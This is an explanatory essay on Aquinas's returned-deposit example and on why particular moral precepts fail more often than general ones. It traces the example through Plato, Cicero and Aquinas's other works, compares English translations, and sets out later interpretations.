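# Aquinas's returned-deposit example and why moral rules fail more often in particular cases

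## What Aquinas says about returning a deposit

Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century theologian and philosopher, gives the returned-deposit example in a short passage of his main work, the *Summa Theologiae*. One person leaves goods with another for safekeeping and later asks for them back. Aquinas says that in most cases the keeper should return them. But if the depositor wants the goods to fight against the country, returning them would do harm, and Aquinas concludes that it would be unreasonable.

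Aquinas uses the case to support a claim about moral rules in general. The most general principles of right action hold for everyone without exception. The more specific rules drawn from them hold only for the most part, and the more detail a rule contains, the more often it fails. Readers of Aquinas still disagree about how to interpret the passage. If a sound and ordinary rule like this one can fail, other rules may fail too, and it is not obvious which. But the rule may not have failed, because "return what you hold in trust" may be a loose way of stating a longer rule that handles the enemy's case correctly.

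### Law, natural law and precept

Aquinas (about 1225–1274) was a Dominican friar from southern Italy who taught in Paris and Italy. His teacher was Albert the Great, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Practical Reason*, wrote the first Latin commentary on the whole of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. In the deposit passage, Aquinas draws on Aristotle for the distinction his argument depends on.

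Aquinas divided the *Summa*, a theology textbook, into questions and each question into articles. In each article he sets out objections to the view he defends, quotes an authority against them, gives his own answer and replies to each objection. The deposit example appears in the first half of the second part, in question 94, article 4 (abbreviated I-II q.94 a.4).

That question belongs to a long treatment of law. In question 90, *The Essence of Law*, Aquinas defines law as an ordering by reason, aimed at the common good, that whoever has charge of a community makes and announces. This definition covers more than statutes. Aquinas believes that God governs the universe by reason, and he calls that governance eternal law. Every creature shares in eternal law by having inclinations toward its own proper activity and ends. Human beings also share in it through reason, because they can understand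 their ends and direct themselves and others. In question 91, *The Different Kinds of Law*, Aquinas calls this rational sharing natural law. For most purposes, one can set the theology aside and take natural law to mean the principles of right action that human reason can grasp without revelation. Aquinas's version is the standard one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* uses it as the starting point for defining natural law theory.

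A precept is a directive of practical reason, the reasoning people do about how to act. Examples are "honour your parents" and "return what you hold in trust". Aquinas compares precepts to the propositions of a science. A person deciding what to do reasons from general propositions about action to a particular action, as a geometer reasons from general propositions to theorems.

Aquinas sets out his starting points in question 94, which Alfred Freddoso has translated under its own title, *The Natural Law*. The first precept is that people should do and pursue good and avoid evil. Aquinas gives it the place in practical reasoning that the principle of non-contradiction has in theoretical reasoning, as an unproved starting point on which everything else rests. He works out what is good from what human beings are naturally inclined toward. Like everything else that exists, they tend to preserve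 themselves; like other animals, they mate and bring up their young; and because they have reason, they want to know the truth about God and to live in society. Article 3 adds an inclination to act according to reason, and Aquinas will derive the deposit precept from this one.

Aquinas calls the most general precepts common principles, and the more specific ones that people derive from them particular conclusions.

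### How a conclusion comes from a principle

In *Human Law*, the next question of the *Summa*, Aquinas explains two ways of getting from a common principle to something more definite. One is to draw a conclusion, much as a science does. For example, "one should not kill" follows from "one should not do evil to anyone." The other is to fill in details, as a builder does in giving a house a particular shape. Under natural law, wrongdoers should be punished, but lawmakers decide the kind and amount of punishment.

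A specification gets its force from human law alone, while a conclusion keeps some of the force of natural law even after legislators write it into a code. Aquinas introduces the deposit precept as a conclusion, or something like one, so it is supposed to follow from what reason requires of everyone. Its failure in the enemy's case is therefore more surprising than the failure of a speed limit on one road, since a speed limit is a choice among several reasonable numbers.

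In *The Moral Precepts of the Old Law*, Aquinas also sorts moral precepts into three levels by how easy they are to know. The first principles, such as the commands to love God and neighbour, are so evident that nobody can judge wrongly about them. The Ten Commandments are more specific, and an ordinary person can quickly see the reason for them, although a few people's judgment is corrupt enough to miss it. The reasons for the remaining precepts, such as standing up in the presence of the old, are clear only to the wise, who have to teach everyone else. Aquinas writes that the Ten Commandments contain the first principles as a conclusion contains its premises, and contain the precepts of the wise as premises contain a conclusion.

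Aquinas does not place the deposit precept on this scale. It would be odd to put it near the bottom, since most children understand that a borrowed or entrusted thing has to be returned. So even someone who knows the precept perfectly well can meet a case in which following it would be wrong.

### The argument of article 4

In Article 4, Aquinas asks whether natural law is the same for everyone. He begins with three reasons to doubt it. First, Gratian, who compiled the standard collection of church law in the twelfth century, wrote that natural law is what the Law and the Gospel contain, but not everyone obeys the Gospel. Second, Aristotle said that what is just always varies for some people. Third, if natural law follows natural inclination, then people with different inclinations, such as to pleasure or to honours, should have different laws. Against these reasons, Aquinas quotes Isidore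 of Seville, a seventh-century bishop, who wrote that natural law is common to all nations.

Aquinas begins his own answer with a point from Aristotle's *Physics*, that reason moves from the common to the particular. It does so both in its speculative use, which aims at knowing something, and in its practical use, which aims at doing something. Speculative reason deals mainly with necessary things, which cannot be other than they are. Practical reason deals with contingent things, such as human actions, which can turn out one way or another.

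Aquinas illustrates speculative reason with geometry. The three angles of a triangle equal two right angles, and this is true for everybody, including the many people who do not know it. Aquinas thinks everyone knows the axioms equally. Fewer people know the theorems, but they are no less true.

Practical reason has equally firm starting points, common principles that are true for everyone and that everyone knows. People differ in whether they know the more specific conclusions, as they do about triangles. Unlike conclusions in geometry, however, these are not always right for everyone. Aquinas writes, in a line later writers often quote, *quanto magis ad propria descenditur, tanto magis invenitur defectus* (the further one descends to particulars, the more failure one finds).

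The deposit is there to illustrate this. Set out in order, the reasoning goes:

1. It is right and true for everyone to act according to reason.
2. From this it follows, as a sort of particular conclusion, that keepers should return deposits.
3. That conclusion is true for the most part.
4. In some case it may happen that returning a deposit is harmful and consequently unreasonable, for instance if someone asks for it in order to attack the country.

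Aquinas leaves the reader to conclude that, by the first step, the keeper should not return the goods if returning them would be unreasonable.

Aquinas condemns the return on the same principle that supports the deposit precept, which is to act according to reason. Following that principle usually means giving the goods back, but here it means keeping them, so the common principle still holds in this case. Aquinas does not set the deposit precept against a second precept, such as "defend your country", and declare the second one stronger.

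It is also unclear what "follows" means in step 2. In geometry, a theorem that follows from true axioms must be true. Here the principle is true in every case, but the conclusion is false in some. Either practical conclusions follow from their principles in some weaker way than theorems do, or the conclusion as Aquinas words it is incomplete and the full version would never fail. Much of the later disagreement arises because he does not say which.

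The article also doesn't specify how bad the harm must be, or how sure of it the keeper must be, before returning the deposit becomes unreasonable. Aquinas links harmful (*damnosum*) to unreasonable (*irrationabile*) with only a "consequently". His example is an attack on the country, which is a grave and public harm, and probably nobody would dispute his conclusion there. But a depositor might also want his money back to drink himself to death, or to pay for a lawsuit that will ruin a neighbour.

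Aquinas then says that the precept fails more often the more particular it becomes, as when someone says that keepers should return deposits with such and such a guarantee, or in such and such a manner. Each added condition gives the rule another way to fail. Detail might seem to make a rule safer, but the conditions he mentions concern how the keeper is to return the deposit. For example, a rule that keepers must return deposits in person, against a signed receipt, still fails when the depositor is an enemy, and it also fails when the keeper is ill or the depositor cannot write. (Clauses that carve out exceptions raise further problems.) Aquinas ends the sentence by saying that the failure may lie either in returning or in not returning, *vel in reddendo vel in non reddendo*. The receipt rule can fail in the second way, since a keeper who follows it will withhold the goods of an honest man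 who cannot sign his name.

### Failure in correctness and failure in knowledge

In summing up his answer, Aquinas distinguishes two ways a particular conclusion can fail. It can fail in correctness, when acting on it would be wrong in the case at hand, or in knowledge, when it is right but some people do not know it.

Aquinas attributes failures in correctness to particular impediments, just as things in nature that come into being and pass away fall short in a few cases because something gets in their way. An acorn grows into an oak unless a frost kills it or a pig eats it, and no one takes the eaten acorn as evidence about what acorns are. Similarly, the case of an enemy who comes to reclaim a deposit is no reason to think that keepers may generally hold on to deposits. The comparison is limited because an acorn that rots has gone wrong as an acorn, whereas the keeper who refuses the enemy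 has done nothing wrong. Any defect is in the fit between the precept and the case.

Failures in knowledge, by contrast, occur when passion, bad custom or a bad natural disposition damages someone's reason. Aquinas's example is the ancient Germans, who according to Julius Caesar saw nothing wrong in banditry, although it is expressly against natural law. On Aquinas's account, banditry was wrong for the Germans even though they failed to see it. Caesar's report is narrower than Aquinas's summary. In the sixth book of the *Gallic War*, he says that the Germans attached no disgrace to robberies committed outside the borders of their own tribe.

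To tell whether a precept fails in correctness or people just fail to recognize it, one can ask what a well-informed person with sound judgment would do. That person would not join the raid, whatever the neighbours thought of raiding, but would set the deposit precept aside if asked to return weapons to an invader. Disagreement about a precept is therefore poor evidence that it ever fails in correctness, since the people who reject it may be mistaken, like Caesar's Germans. Agreement does not show that a precept always holds, either, since everyone might accept that keepers should return deposits and the precept would still fail when the invader came.

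A third kind of mistake falls between these. A keeper might know the precept and know what the depositor plans, but return the goods anyway because they belong to the depositor. Aquinas discusses something close to this in article 6 of *The Natural Law*, where he asks whether natural law can disappear from the human heart. He answers that the common principles cannot, but that desire or some other passion can stop a person from applying a principle to a particular act. Secondary precepts, his usual name for the particular conclusions, can disappear altogether through bad arguments or corrupt habits and customs.

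Aquinas applies these results in his replies to the objections. Aristotle's remark that justice varies is true of particular conclusions, he says, which are right for the most part and fail in a few cases, but not of the common principles. He grants that people have different inclinations, but holds that it is right for everyone that reason should rule them all. Gratian, he says, meant that the Law and the Gospel contain the whole natural law along with much that lies beyond it.

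### Change by subtraction

Article 5 asks whether natural law can change, and Aquinas's answer has to be consistent with what he has just said about deposits. He readily accepts change by addition, since both divine and human law have added many useful things to natural law. One of his examples is the division of possessions, which he says human reason, not nature, introduced because it was useful. The deposit precept seems to presuppose that addition, since people could not leave goods with a keeper and claim them back if nobody owned anything.

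Change by subtraction would mean that something stopped being part of natural law. Aquinas rules this out completely for the first principles. He says the secondary precepts never change so far that what they direct stops being right in most cases, but they can change in some particular matter, in a few cases, because special causes hinder their observance. He refers the reader back to article 4, so this "change" appears to be the deposit case again. The precept stays the same, but in an unusual case it does not direct what it usually directs.

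In the same article, Aquinas handles other hard cases differently. One objection is that God told Abraham to kill his innocent son, told the Israelites to carry off the Egyptians' vessels and told Hosea to marry an unfaithful woman, so God must have changed the precepts against killing, theft and adultery. Aquinas replies that theft means taking what belongs to another against the owner's will, and that God owns everything, so the Israelites who took the vessels at God's command committed no theft. He redescribes the act and leaves the precept unchanged, instead of saying that it holds only for the most part. In the deposit case, he still describes the act as refusing to return goods that belong to the enemy, and says that the precept fails. One of the main disagreements among his interpreters is whether the Ten Commandments could ever fail in the way the deposit precept does.

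### Kinds of precept, objects and prudence

Interpreters of the passage rely on a few more of Aquinas's terms, and on one that is more recent.

An affirmative precept, such as "return what you hold in trust," requires people to do something. It is always in force, but people do not have to act on it at every moment, so the keeper need not get up in the night to look for the depositor. A negative precept, such as "do not steal," forbids something and binds at every moment. Aquinas explains the difference in a discussion of whether one must correct other people's faults. Sinful acts are bad in themselves, so nobody can do them well at any time or place. Virtuous acts need the right circumstances, and someone who corrects a friend at the wrong moment may do no good. The deposit precept may be able to fail because it is affirmative. That may be only part of the reason, though, since a keeper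 who turns away a depositor standing in front of him is doing more than waiting for a convenient time.

"Moral absolute" is a modern expression for a negative precept without exceptions that forbids a kind of act described in non-moral words, such as "never have intercourse with another person's spouse". The condition about non-moral words keeps the idea from being trivial. If "murder" just means wrongful killing, then "never murder" has no exceptions, but it doesn't help anyone work out which killings are wrongful.

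The object of an act is what the agent chooses to do, under the description that fixes what kind of act it is. Question 18, *The Goodness and Badness of Human Acts in General*, gives the examples of using what is one's own, which is good in kind, and taking what belongs to another, which is bad in kind. An act also has circumstances, such as time and place, and an end for which the agent does it. Aquinas calls an act good without qualification only if all of these are in order. One could therefore say that returning a deposit to an enemy is good in kind but bad because of the circumstances. But Aquinas also allows some circumstances to enter into the object and change the kind of act, and he says that this happens whenever a circumstance turns a good act into a bad one. *Treatise on Action*, Freddoso's notes on this part of the *Summa*, accordingly counts these circumstances as part of the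 object, together with the act's immediate end. The morally relevant description of the keeper's choice might then be something like "arming an attacker" rather than "returning a deposit". Whether one says that the precept failed therefore depends heavily on how one describes the act.

Prudence, or practical wisdom, is the virtue of judging and directing what to do here and now. In *Summa Th. II-II*, question 47, article 3, Aquinas says that prudent people must know both the universal principles of reason and the singular matters in which they act, because no one can apply one thing to another without knowing both. In question 49, he gives the example of showing someone signs of love, which is in itself a fitting way to win their love but can fail if they are proud or suspect flattery. Someone keeping another man's sword needs the same attention to circumstances to notice that the owner asking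 for it back has an army camped outside the town.

### Where the translations differ

The English translations reflect some of the disagreement about the passage. The table compares Freddoso's translation with the older one by the English Dominicans, *Of The Natural Law*, and with the version in *Thomas Aquinas on Natural Law and Positive Law*.

| Latin | Freddoso | English Dominicans | *Natural Law and Positive Law* |
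|---|---|---|---|
| *ut in pluribus* | "in the greater number of cases" | "for the majority of cases" | "for the most part" |
| *defectus* | "exceptions" | "defects" | "exceptions" |
| *quasi conclusio propria* | "a sort of particular conclusion" | "a proper conclusion" | "a particular conclusion" |
| *hoc* (what fails more often) | "[the original rule]" | "this principle" | "the particular conclusion" |
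| *si aliquis petat ad impugnandam patriam* | "if someone were seeking to harm your country" | "if they are claimed for the purpose of fighting against one's country" | "if the owner should be seeking to attack one's country" |

*Ut in pluribus* ("for the most part") can mean "in most cases" or "normally", as in "acorns grow into oaks". During a civil war, most people who ask for their weapons back may intend to use them on their fellow citizens. If Aquinas is counting cases, the precept to return deposits would then no longer hold for the most part, at least for weapons. If he means "normally", it still would. Article 5 gives some support to the second reading, since Aquinas says there that what natural law directs is always right for the most part, and he makes no allowance for bad times.

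*Defectus* means a falling short, and is closer to "defect" than to "exception." Calling the deposit case an exception suggests that it lies outside the precept, while calling it a defect suggests that the precept covers the case but gives the wrong answer.

Two of the three translators omit *quasi* ("as it were", "a sort of") where Aquinas introduces the precept, although all three keep it when he repeats the idea a few lines later. The word gives some reason to doubt that he meant a strict deduction.

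When Aquinas says that "this" (*hoc*) fails more often as conditions are added, the simpler reading is that he means the rule with those conditions included, since his example is a rule of that kind ("with such and such a guarantee"). Freddoso instead supplies "the original rule" in brackets, which implies that the plain precept about deposits is the one that fails more often.

The translations also differ on the depositor who would attack the country. *Petat* means "asks for" or "claims", and on the Dominicans' reading he wants these particular goods for the attack. Freddoso and the *Natural Law and Positive Law* version say that he seeks to harm or attack the country, but don't link this to the goods. Suppose he left a sword and a set of cooking pots. On the looser wording, the keeper might keep both. On the Dominicans' wording, which follows the Latin more closely, the keeper has a reason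 to keep the sword but should return the pots unless the army needs them for the campaign.

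## The example in Plato, Cicero and Aquinas's other works

Before Aquinas, Plato and Cicero had both described a keeper who ought to refuse to return a deposit. Aquinas also discusses the case in several other places, where he gives reasons and practical instructions that he leaves out of question 94.

### Plato's mad friend

The oldest surviving version comes early in the *Republic*, Plato's dialogue about justice from the fourth century BC. Cephalus, a rich old man, tells Socrates that the great advantage of money is that it lets a decent person die without having cheated anyone and without owing sacrifices to a god or money to a man. Socrates takes from this a definition of justice as telling the truth and giving back what one has received. He then imagines that someone is given weapons by a friend of sound mind, who later goes mad and asks for them back. He says everyone would agree that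 it would be wrong to return them or to tell the friend the whole truth. Cephalus accepts this, so the definition fails.

A single counterexample, however rare, is enough to refute a definition, because a definition has to fit everything it defines. Aquinas offers his precept as a rule for action that holds for the most part, so an occasional exception like the mad friend does not count against it. He therefore keeps the formula that Socrates discards, although he and Plato would give the keeper of the deposit the same advice.

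Cephalus leaves to see to a sacrifice, and his son Polemarchus takes over the argument with a saying of the poet Simonides, that it is just to give everyone what he is owed. Socrates returns to the example of the madman, since the weapons are presumably still owed to him. Polemarchus answers that Simonides meant that friends owe one another good, and the two agree that a man who gives gold back to a friend, when this will do harm, is not paying what he owes. If "owed" is understood this way, the mad friend is not an exception. Some of Aquinas's later readers repair the deposit precept in much the same way. But Polemarchus then has to say what people owe their enemies, and he answers that they owe them harm. Socrates goes on to argue that a just person harms nobody.

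Nobody in Plato's version threatens the country. Aquinas could not have read the *Republic*, because no Latin translation existed until the early fifteenth century, so the enemy of the country in his example must come from somewhere else.

### Cicero's depositor at war

The most likely source is *On Duties* (*De officiis*), which the Roman statesman Cicero wrote for his son in 44 BC. He discusses deposits twice, first in book I (I.31), where he observes that the acts that seem most worthy of a just man, such as returning a deposit or keeping a promise, sometimes become unjust. He says people should then return to the foundations of justice, which are to harm nobody and to serve the common interest. When circumstances change what these require, duty changes too. For example, an advocate who has promised to appear in court may stay at home if his son falls dangerously ill, and his client would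 misunderstand duty if he complained of being deserted.

Like Cicero, Aquinas bases a duty that usually holds on a fixed principle. But Cicero's principles are more specific. Anyone who accepts them can see at once why the goods should not be returned to the enemy, whereas Aquinas starts from "act according to reason" and has to add that returning them would be harmful.

In the third book (III.95), Cicero gives the case after some disastrous promises from mythology. The Sun let his son Phaethon drive his chariot because he had promised to, and lightning killed the boy. Agamemnon sacrificed his daughter to keep a vow. If a man leaves his sword with someone while sane and asks for it back while mad, Cicero thinks it would be wrong to return it. If a man leaves money and then makes war on his country, Cicero thinks the keeper should not return that either, because returning the money would be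 acting against the republic, which ought to be dearest to him.

The duty lapses here because returning the deposit would harm the republic, not simply because the depositor is an enemy. Elsewhere in the book, Cicero insists on keeping faith with enemies. His hero is Regulus, a Roman general whom the Carthaginians captured and sent to Rome, under oath to return if the Senate did not release certain prisoners. Regulus advised the Senate not to release them and then went back to Carthage. Keeping his oath did Rome no harm, though his captors killed him by depriving him of sleep.

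Aquinas uses the same two depositors, sometimes together and sometimes singly:

| Passage | What the madman asks for | What the enemy asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Plato, *Republic* I, 331c | weapons | (no enemy) |
| Cicero, *On Duties* III.95 | a sword | money |
| Aquinas, commentary on *Ethics* V.7 | a sword | money for arms |
| *Summa* I-II q.94 a.4 | (no madman) | a deposit, to attack the country |
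| *Summa* II-II q.51 a.4 | (no madman) | a deposit |
| *Summa* II-II q.57 a.2 | weapons | weapons |
| *Summa* II-II q.62 a.5 | a sword | (no enemy) |
| *Summa* II-II q.120 a.1 | a sword | a deposit, to attack the country |

Aquinas does not credit the example to Cicero in any of these passages. The best evidence of a debt is his commentary on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, where the madman wants a sword and the traitor wants money, in Cicero's order. Someone inventing the case would more naturally have the enemy ask for his weapons, as Aquinas himself does in question 57, so the request for money suggests a borrowing. Aquinas also knew *On Duties*, since he cites it by name in his treatise on justice. The madman alone would be weak evidence, because Augustine had also used him, in an exposition of the fifth psalm, where the keeper must hold on to the sword until its owner recovers his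 wits. Cicero is the probable origin of the hostile depositor, though Aquinas may have learned of the two cases at second hand, through a teacher or a collection of extracts.

Cicero does not say that the depositor will spend the money on the war. Aquinas adds this in his commentary with the phrase "money for arms", and in question 120 the depositor again asks for the goods in order to attack the country. Both passages support the English Dominicans' translation of article 4, in which the depositor wants the deposited goods for the fighting.

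### Aristotle on what is just by nature

Cicero assumes that duties change with circumstances. Aristotle had asked whether anything that changes can be just by nature. In *Nicomachean Ethics* V.7 he divides political justice, the kind that holds among free and equal citizens, into natural and legal. Natural justice has the same force everywhere, whatever people think. Legal justice covers matters that are indifferent until a city makes a rule about them, for example that the ransom for a prisoner is one mina (a sum of silver) or that people must sacrifice a goat and not two sheep.

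Aristotle reports that some people think all justice is legal. They argue that whatever is natural cannot change, as fire burns both in Greece and in Persia, but they see what counts as just changing all the time. Aristotle partly agrees. He says that perhaps nothing natural changes among the gods, but that among human beings some things are just by nature and all of them can vary. Similarly, the right hand is stronger by nature, yet everyone could become ambidextrous. He compares legal justice to the measures for wine and corn, which are larger in wholesale markets than in retail ones.

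Aristotle does not explain how natural justice can have the same force everywhere and still vary. In *A mutabilidade do justo por natureza nas interpretações escolásticas de Aristóteles* (2022), Cabral and Mateus compare Aquinas with two later Spanish theologians. They suggest that Aristotle may have thought the problem had no theoretical solution. On this reading, what varies depends on particular cases within a particular society, so a mature person living there has to work it out in practice.

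### Aquinas's answer in the commentary

Aquinas wrote his commentary on the *Ethics* at about the time he was writing the second part of the *Summa*. In it, he gives the people who deny natural justice an argument that is not in Aristotle's text. He identifies these people as followers of the Greek philosopher Aristippus. They say that nothing seems more just than returning a deposit, and yet one must not return a sword to a madman or money to a traitor who wants it for arms. They conclude that nothing is just by nature, an objection Aquinas has to answer.

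Aquinas uses Aristotle's example of the right hand but slightly changes the comparison, from what is possible to how often something happens. Aristotle had said that everyone could become ambidextrous, while Aquinas says that the right hand is stronger in most people and that a few are ambidextrous. He can then say the same about deposits. Returning them is naturally just, and people must do it in most cases, but in a few cases this changes.

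Aquinas also answers the worry that everything that is just might change. Even changeable things, he says, have essences that do not change. A human being is always an animal, although the dispositions, actions and movements that follow from human nature vary in a few cases. Similarly, whatever belongs to the essence of justice can never change. His example is that one must not steal, because stealing is an injustice. What follows from the essence of justice, however, does change in a few cases. He doesn't repeat the deposit example here, but it evidently belongs to this second group.

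The word "theft" already means a wrongful taking, just as "murder" can mean a wrongful killing, which makes the example of theft less helpful. A precept against wrongfully withholding deposits would be just as unchangeable as the one against theft. So Aquinas may have found a real difference between two kinds of act, or he may have compared a rule whose wording already allows for exceptions with one whose wording does not.

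The commentary also makes it harder to understand how the deposit precept "follows". A few paragraphs earlier, Aquinas explains that a conclusion follows necessarily from its premises, and that natural justice exists always and everywhere, so whatever follows from it as a conclusion is also natural justice. A strict conclusion should not fail in a few cases. Perhaps the deposit precept follows only in the looser sense in which having a stronger right hand follows from being human. This would fit the qualifier *quasi* ("a sort of") in article 4.

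Aquinas holds that natural justice is the same everywhere because human nature is the same everywhere. As Cabral and Mateus observe, Aristotle never says this explicitly. Aristotle is discussing justice among the citizens of a city, and by "nature" he may mean the nature of each thing, with the human hand as only one example. Cabral and Mateus think Aquinas's interpretation is sound, but one of several possible.

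### Question 57: the corrupt will

In the *Summa*, Aquinas answers nearly the same objection in the second half of the second part, question 57, article 2. That question is about right (*ius*), meaning what is due to another person, whereas question 94 is about law. The Jacques Maritain Center's *Elements of Moral Theology*, an older English digest of Aquinas, gives his standard case of natural right, in which someone gives back exactly as much as he has received. Returning a deposit is a very clear example of this.

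The objector says that what is natural never changes, but every rule of human right fails in some case, so no right is natural. Aquinas replies that what is natural would never change for a being whose nature never changed. Human nature does change, so what is natural to human beings can sometimes fail. If human nature were always in order, people would always have to return deposits. But the human will is sometimes corrupt, and then the keeper must refuse, in case the depositor misuses the goods. In the translation on New Advent, a Catholic website, the depositor who asks for his weapons is "a madman or an enemy of the common weal".

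In article 4 of question 94, Aquinas attributes the failure of precepts to unspecified "particular impediments", but here he identifies the impediment as a corrupt will. This implies that the precept would have no exceptions in a community of good people. However, the madman fits this explanation badly, because he has done nothing wicked and his trouble seems to lie in his reason more than in his will. Aquinas could reply that illness can corrupt a will as well as vice can, but then "corrupt" would mean little more than "likely to do harm".

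### Question 62: what the keeper does with the goods

In article 5 of *Restitution*, question 62 of the same part of the *Summa*, Aquinas asks whether people must always return a thing to the person they took it from. One objection is that nobody may harm anyone, and returning a madman's sword could harm him or others. Aquinas agrees that the keeper should not return a thing when returning it appears gravely harmful to the owner or to someone else. He reasons that restitution is meant to benefit the person who receives it, since possessions are good because they are useful. But the keeper may not make the goods his own. He must either keep them to return at a suitable time or give them to someone who will keep them more safely.

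This reply settles some of what article 4 leaves open. The harm has to be grave, and it may fall on the depositor himself, so a man who wants his money back to drink himself to death seems to be covered. The keeper doesn't need certainty, because Aquinas asks only how the matter appears. He still gives no way of deciding whether a ruinous lawsuit against a neighbour is grave enough. His reason also suits the madman better than the invader. A sword is of no benefit to someone who will cut himself with it, but it may be very useful to a competent soldier, and the harm then falls on other people. To apply the same reason to the soldier, Aquinas would have to say that winning an unjust war is bad for the winner.

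The ban on appropriating the goods also keeps the refusal from becoming theft. Aquinas says in question 66 that withholding what one owes does the same kind of injury as taking it, so unjust withholding counts as unjust taking. In the commentary he had listed the precept against theft among those that never change. A keeper who refuses to return the traitor's money breaks that precept if he spends it, but not if he locks it in a chest. The traitor still owns the money, and the keeper must return it when that is safe. It is therefore less clear that the precept to return deposits has failed at all, since one could also say that the keeper is obeying it late.

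### Questions 51 and 120: judgment and equity

In question 51 Aquinas discusses several virtues that assist prudence. One is *synesis*, good judgment about what to do according to the common rules. In article 4 he argues that a person also needs *gnome*, the ability to judge well in cases where those rules do not apply. His example is that one should not return a deposit to a man who is attacking the country. The keeper has to judge this case by higher principles than the common rules, and Aquinas thinks that judging by higher principles requires a separate virtue.

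Aquinas compares the case to the birth of a deformed animal. Nobody could predict it from the ordinary power of the seed, but it still falls under some higher cause, and ultimately under God's providence. In reply to an objection, he says that only God can take account of everything that might happen outside the usual course of things, though a more perceptive person can judge more of it than others. So the keeper who refuses to return a deposit to an enemy is still reasoning from principles, but he can't get the answer from the rule about deposits, and some keepers will be better at finding it than others.

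In question 120, article 1, Aquinas discusses *epikeia*, or equity, the virtue of setting aside the letter of a law where following it would defeat the law's purpose. He says that human acts are particular and endlessly varied, so no lawmaker can write a rule that fits every case, and lawmakers attend to what usually happens. The law requires keepers to return deposits because this is usually just, but in some cases it does harm, and he gives both the madman and the attacker as examples. He holds that in such cases it is bad to follow the law and good to set aside its words and do what justice and the common good require. In a reply he adds that people need an authorized interpretation when the case is doubtful, but should act without one when it is plain.

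Aquinas had illustrated this in the commentary, where he explains Aristotle's chapter on equity, with the story of a city that made it a capital crime for foreigners to climb its walls, for fear that they would seize power. When an enemy attacked, some foreigners climbed the walls and helped to defend the city, and it would have been absurd to execute them. Aquinas says that the fault in such cases lies in the nature of the thing, not in the law or the lawmaker, because human affairs do not always go the same way. An anatomist likewise says that people have five fingers while knowing that a few have more or fewer. Just before the story, Aquinas gives the example of returning a sword to a madman.

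The rule about the walls exists only because a city made it, whereas Aquinas has said in the same commentary that returning deposits is just by nature. He also holds, both there and in question 120, that equity corrects only what is legally just, never what is just in itself. If so, it is unclear what equity corrects when the keeper refuses to return the madman's deposit. Perhaps Aquinas means that cities also write the natural precept into their laws, and that equity corrects the written version. Francisco Suárez, a Spanish Jesuit writing in the early seventeenth century, denied that the keeper is using *epikeia*.

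### Bad will or endless variety

Aquinas therefore gives two causes for the precept's failure. In question 57 it fails because the depositor's will is corrupt, and in question 120 it fails because human acts are too varied for any rule to fit them all.

Suppose someone leaves blankets with a keeper, and plague then breaks out in the keeper's house. The owner is a good man who wants them back because the nights are cold, and his village has no plague yet. Nobody's will is corrupt, but returning the blankets may kill the villagers. Question 120 covers this case, and so does the reply in question 62, which requires only that the return appear gravely harmful. Question 57 does not cover it, because Aquinas says there that people with a sound nature would always have to return deposits.

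The passages could be reconciled if the corrupt will is one source of variety among many. Question 57 gives some support for this reading, since its general point is that human nature changes, and it uses the corrupt will to explain the cases of the madman and the enemy. But the sentence about a sound human nature is too strong for this reading, unless Aquinas was thinking only of the trouble depositors usually cause.

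The choice between these two causes affects whether the precept can be stated in full. If bad will were the only cause, one extra clause might be enough: return what you hold in trust, unless the owner is mad or means to do serious harm with it. If the cause is the variety of human acts, the case of the blankets needs another clause, and there is no reason to expect that clause to be the last.

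## The first view: the precept holds for the most part, and prudence finds the exceptions

The simplest reading of article 4 is the literal one. "Return what you hold in trust" is a true precept, but true only for the most part, and in a few cases a keeper who follows it does wrong. The precept is not short for a longer, more accurate one. The keeper recognises the unusual case by prudence, which no list of precepts could replace.

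On this view, the precept is a generalisation about what justice usually requires, true in the way that "acorns grow into oaks" is true. It is more than a rule of thumb, which people can drop without regret when they have a better idea, because the owner still has a claim on the sword while the keeper withholds it.

Aquinas's text favours this reading. He never states the longer precept, although article 4 would be the natural place for it, and when he adds conditions to the short one, he says they make it fail more often. In question 51 he introduces a separate virtue, *gnome*, for judging cases that the common rules do not fit. If there were a complete rule about deposits, remembering it would seem to be enough. Neither point is conclusive, since Aquinas may have expected his readers to work out the longer precept themselves, and they might need *gnome* to do it.

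In *Aquinas (On Natural Law)*, the Italian legal philosopher Francesco Viola observes that Aquinas doesn't list norms. Aquinas names broad areas of human good, such as life, the raising of children, knowledge and society, and leaves people to work out which kinds of action promote or obstruct them. Viola describes this work as judging an action by its relation to its ends, which is looser than deducing a theorem. He adds that a keeper who rightly withholds a deposit is not making an exception to natural law, because withholding it is correct in those circumstances. Article 3 of question 94 supports him. Aquinas says there that everyone's reason tells them to act virtuously, so all virtuous acts, considered as virtuous, belong to natural law, and refusing a madman his sword is one of them. A precept of natural law can therefore fail in a case where natural law as a whole still provides an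 answer.

### González's argument

The Spanish philosopher Ana Marta González developed this reading in a 1999 article in *The Thomist*, after going through the places where Aquinas uses the example. She begins with the object of an act. Many circumstances, such as the day or the weather when the owner collects his sword, don't change the object. But if the owner has gone mad, a keeper who hands over the sword is arming someone who cannot control himself, which is a different kind of act from returning a deposit. The case then falls under a different precept, such as the one against doing harm.

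González concludes that the defect lies in the application of the precept, not in the precept itself. Someone who gives the madman his sword "because deposits must be returned" is right about deposits but has misclassified the case. Aquinas makes a comparable point about human laws in a reply that the moral theologian Rodríguez Luño discusses in a history of *epikeia* (equity). Aquinas says that someone who calls a law badly made is judging the law, whereas someone who says that its words should not be followed in a particular case is judging only that case.

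González needs to explain why madness changes the object when rain does not, and does so by appealing to the purpose of property. People own things because ownership serves human good, and returning a thing normally serves that good by putting it back under its owner's control. Giving the madman his sword would defeat the purpose of returning things, while rain has no bearing on it.

This explanation also fits the case of the invader better than the one in question 62, which rests on the benefit to the recipient. If property exists for the good of people who live together, and not just each owner's good, then an invader who wants his money back to buy arms is using the institution of property against the people it is meant to benefit.

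On González's view, natural law therefore cannot be reduced to a code. Those who draft a code have to list the circumstances that matter, and they can list only the ones they think of. A keeper who understands what property is for can deal with cases that nobody listed. If plague has broken out in his house, he will see that he should not return a neighbour's blankets, even if he knows of no rule about it.

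The first two steps are in some tension with article 4. If the madman's case falls under another precept, the precept about deposits may not have failed at all. García-Huidobro (2010), in *¿Cabe aplicar la equidad a la ley natural?*, a study of Suárez, says that a different norm applies in such a case because the keeper must now decide whether to take a direct part in someone else's wrongdoing, rather than how to return a deposit. This reading leads easily to the rival view that the deposit precept, properly understood, never fails. González can avoid that conclusion if she holds that nobody can say in advance where the precept stops applying. Even so, Aquinas writes that the precept itself, as a conclusion, falls short in correctness, which is a stronger claim than that people sometimes misapply it.

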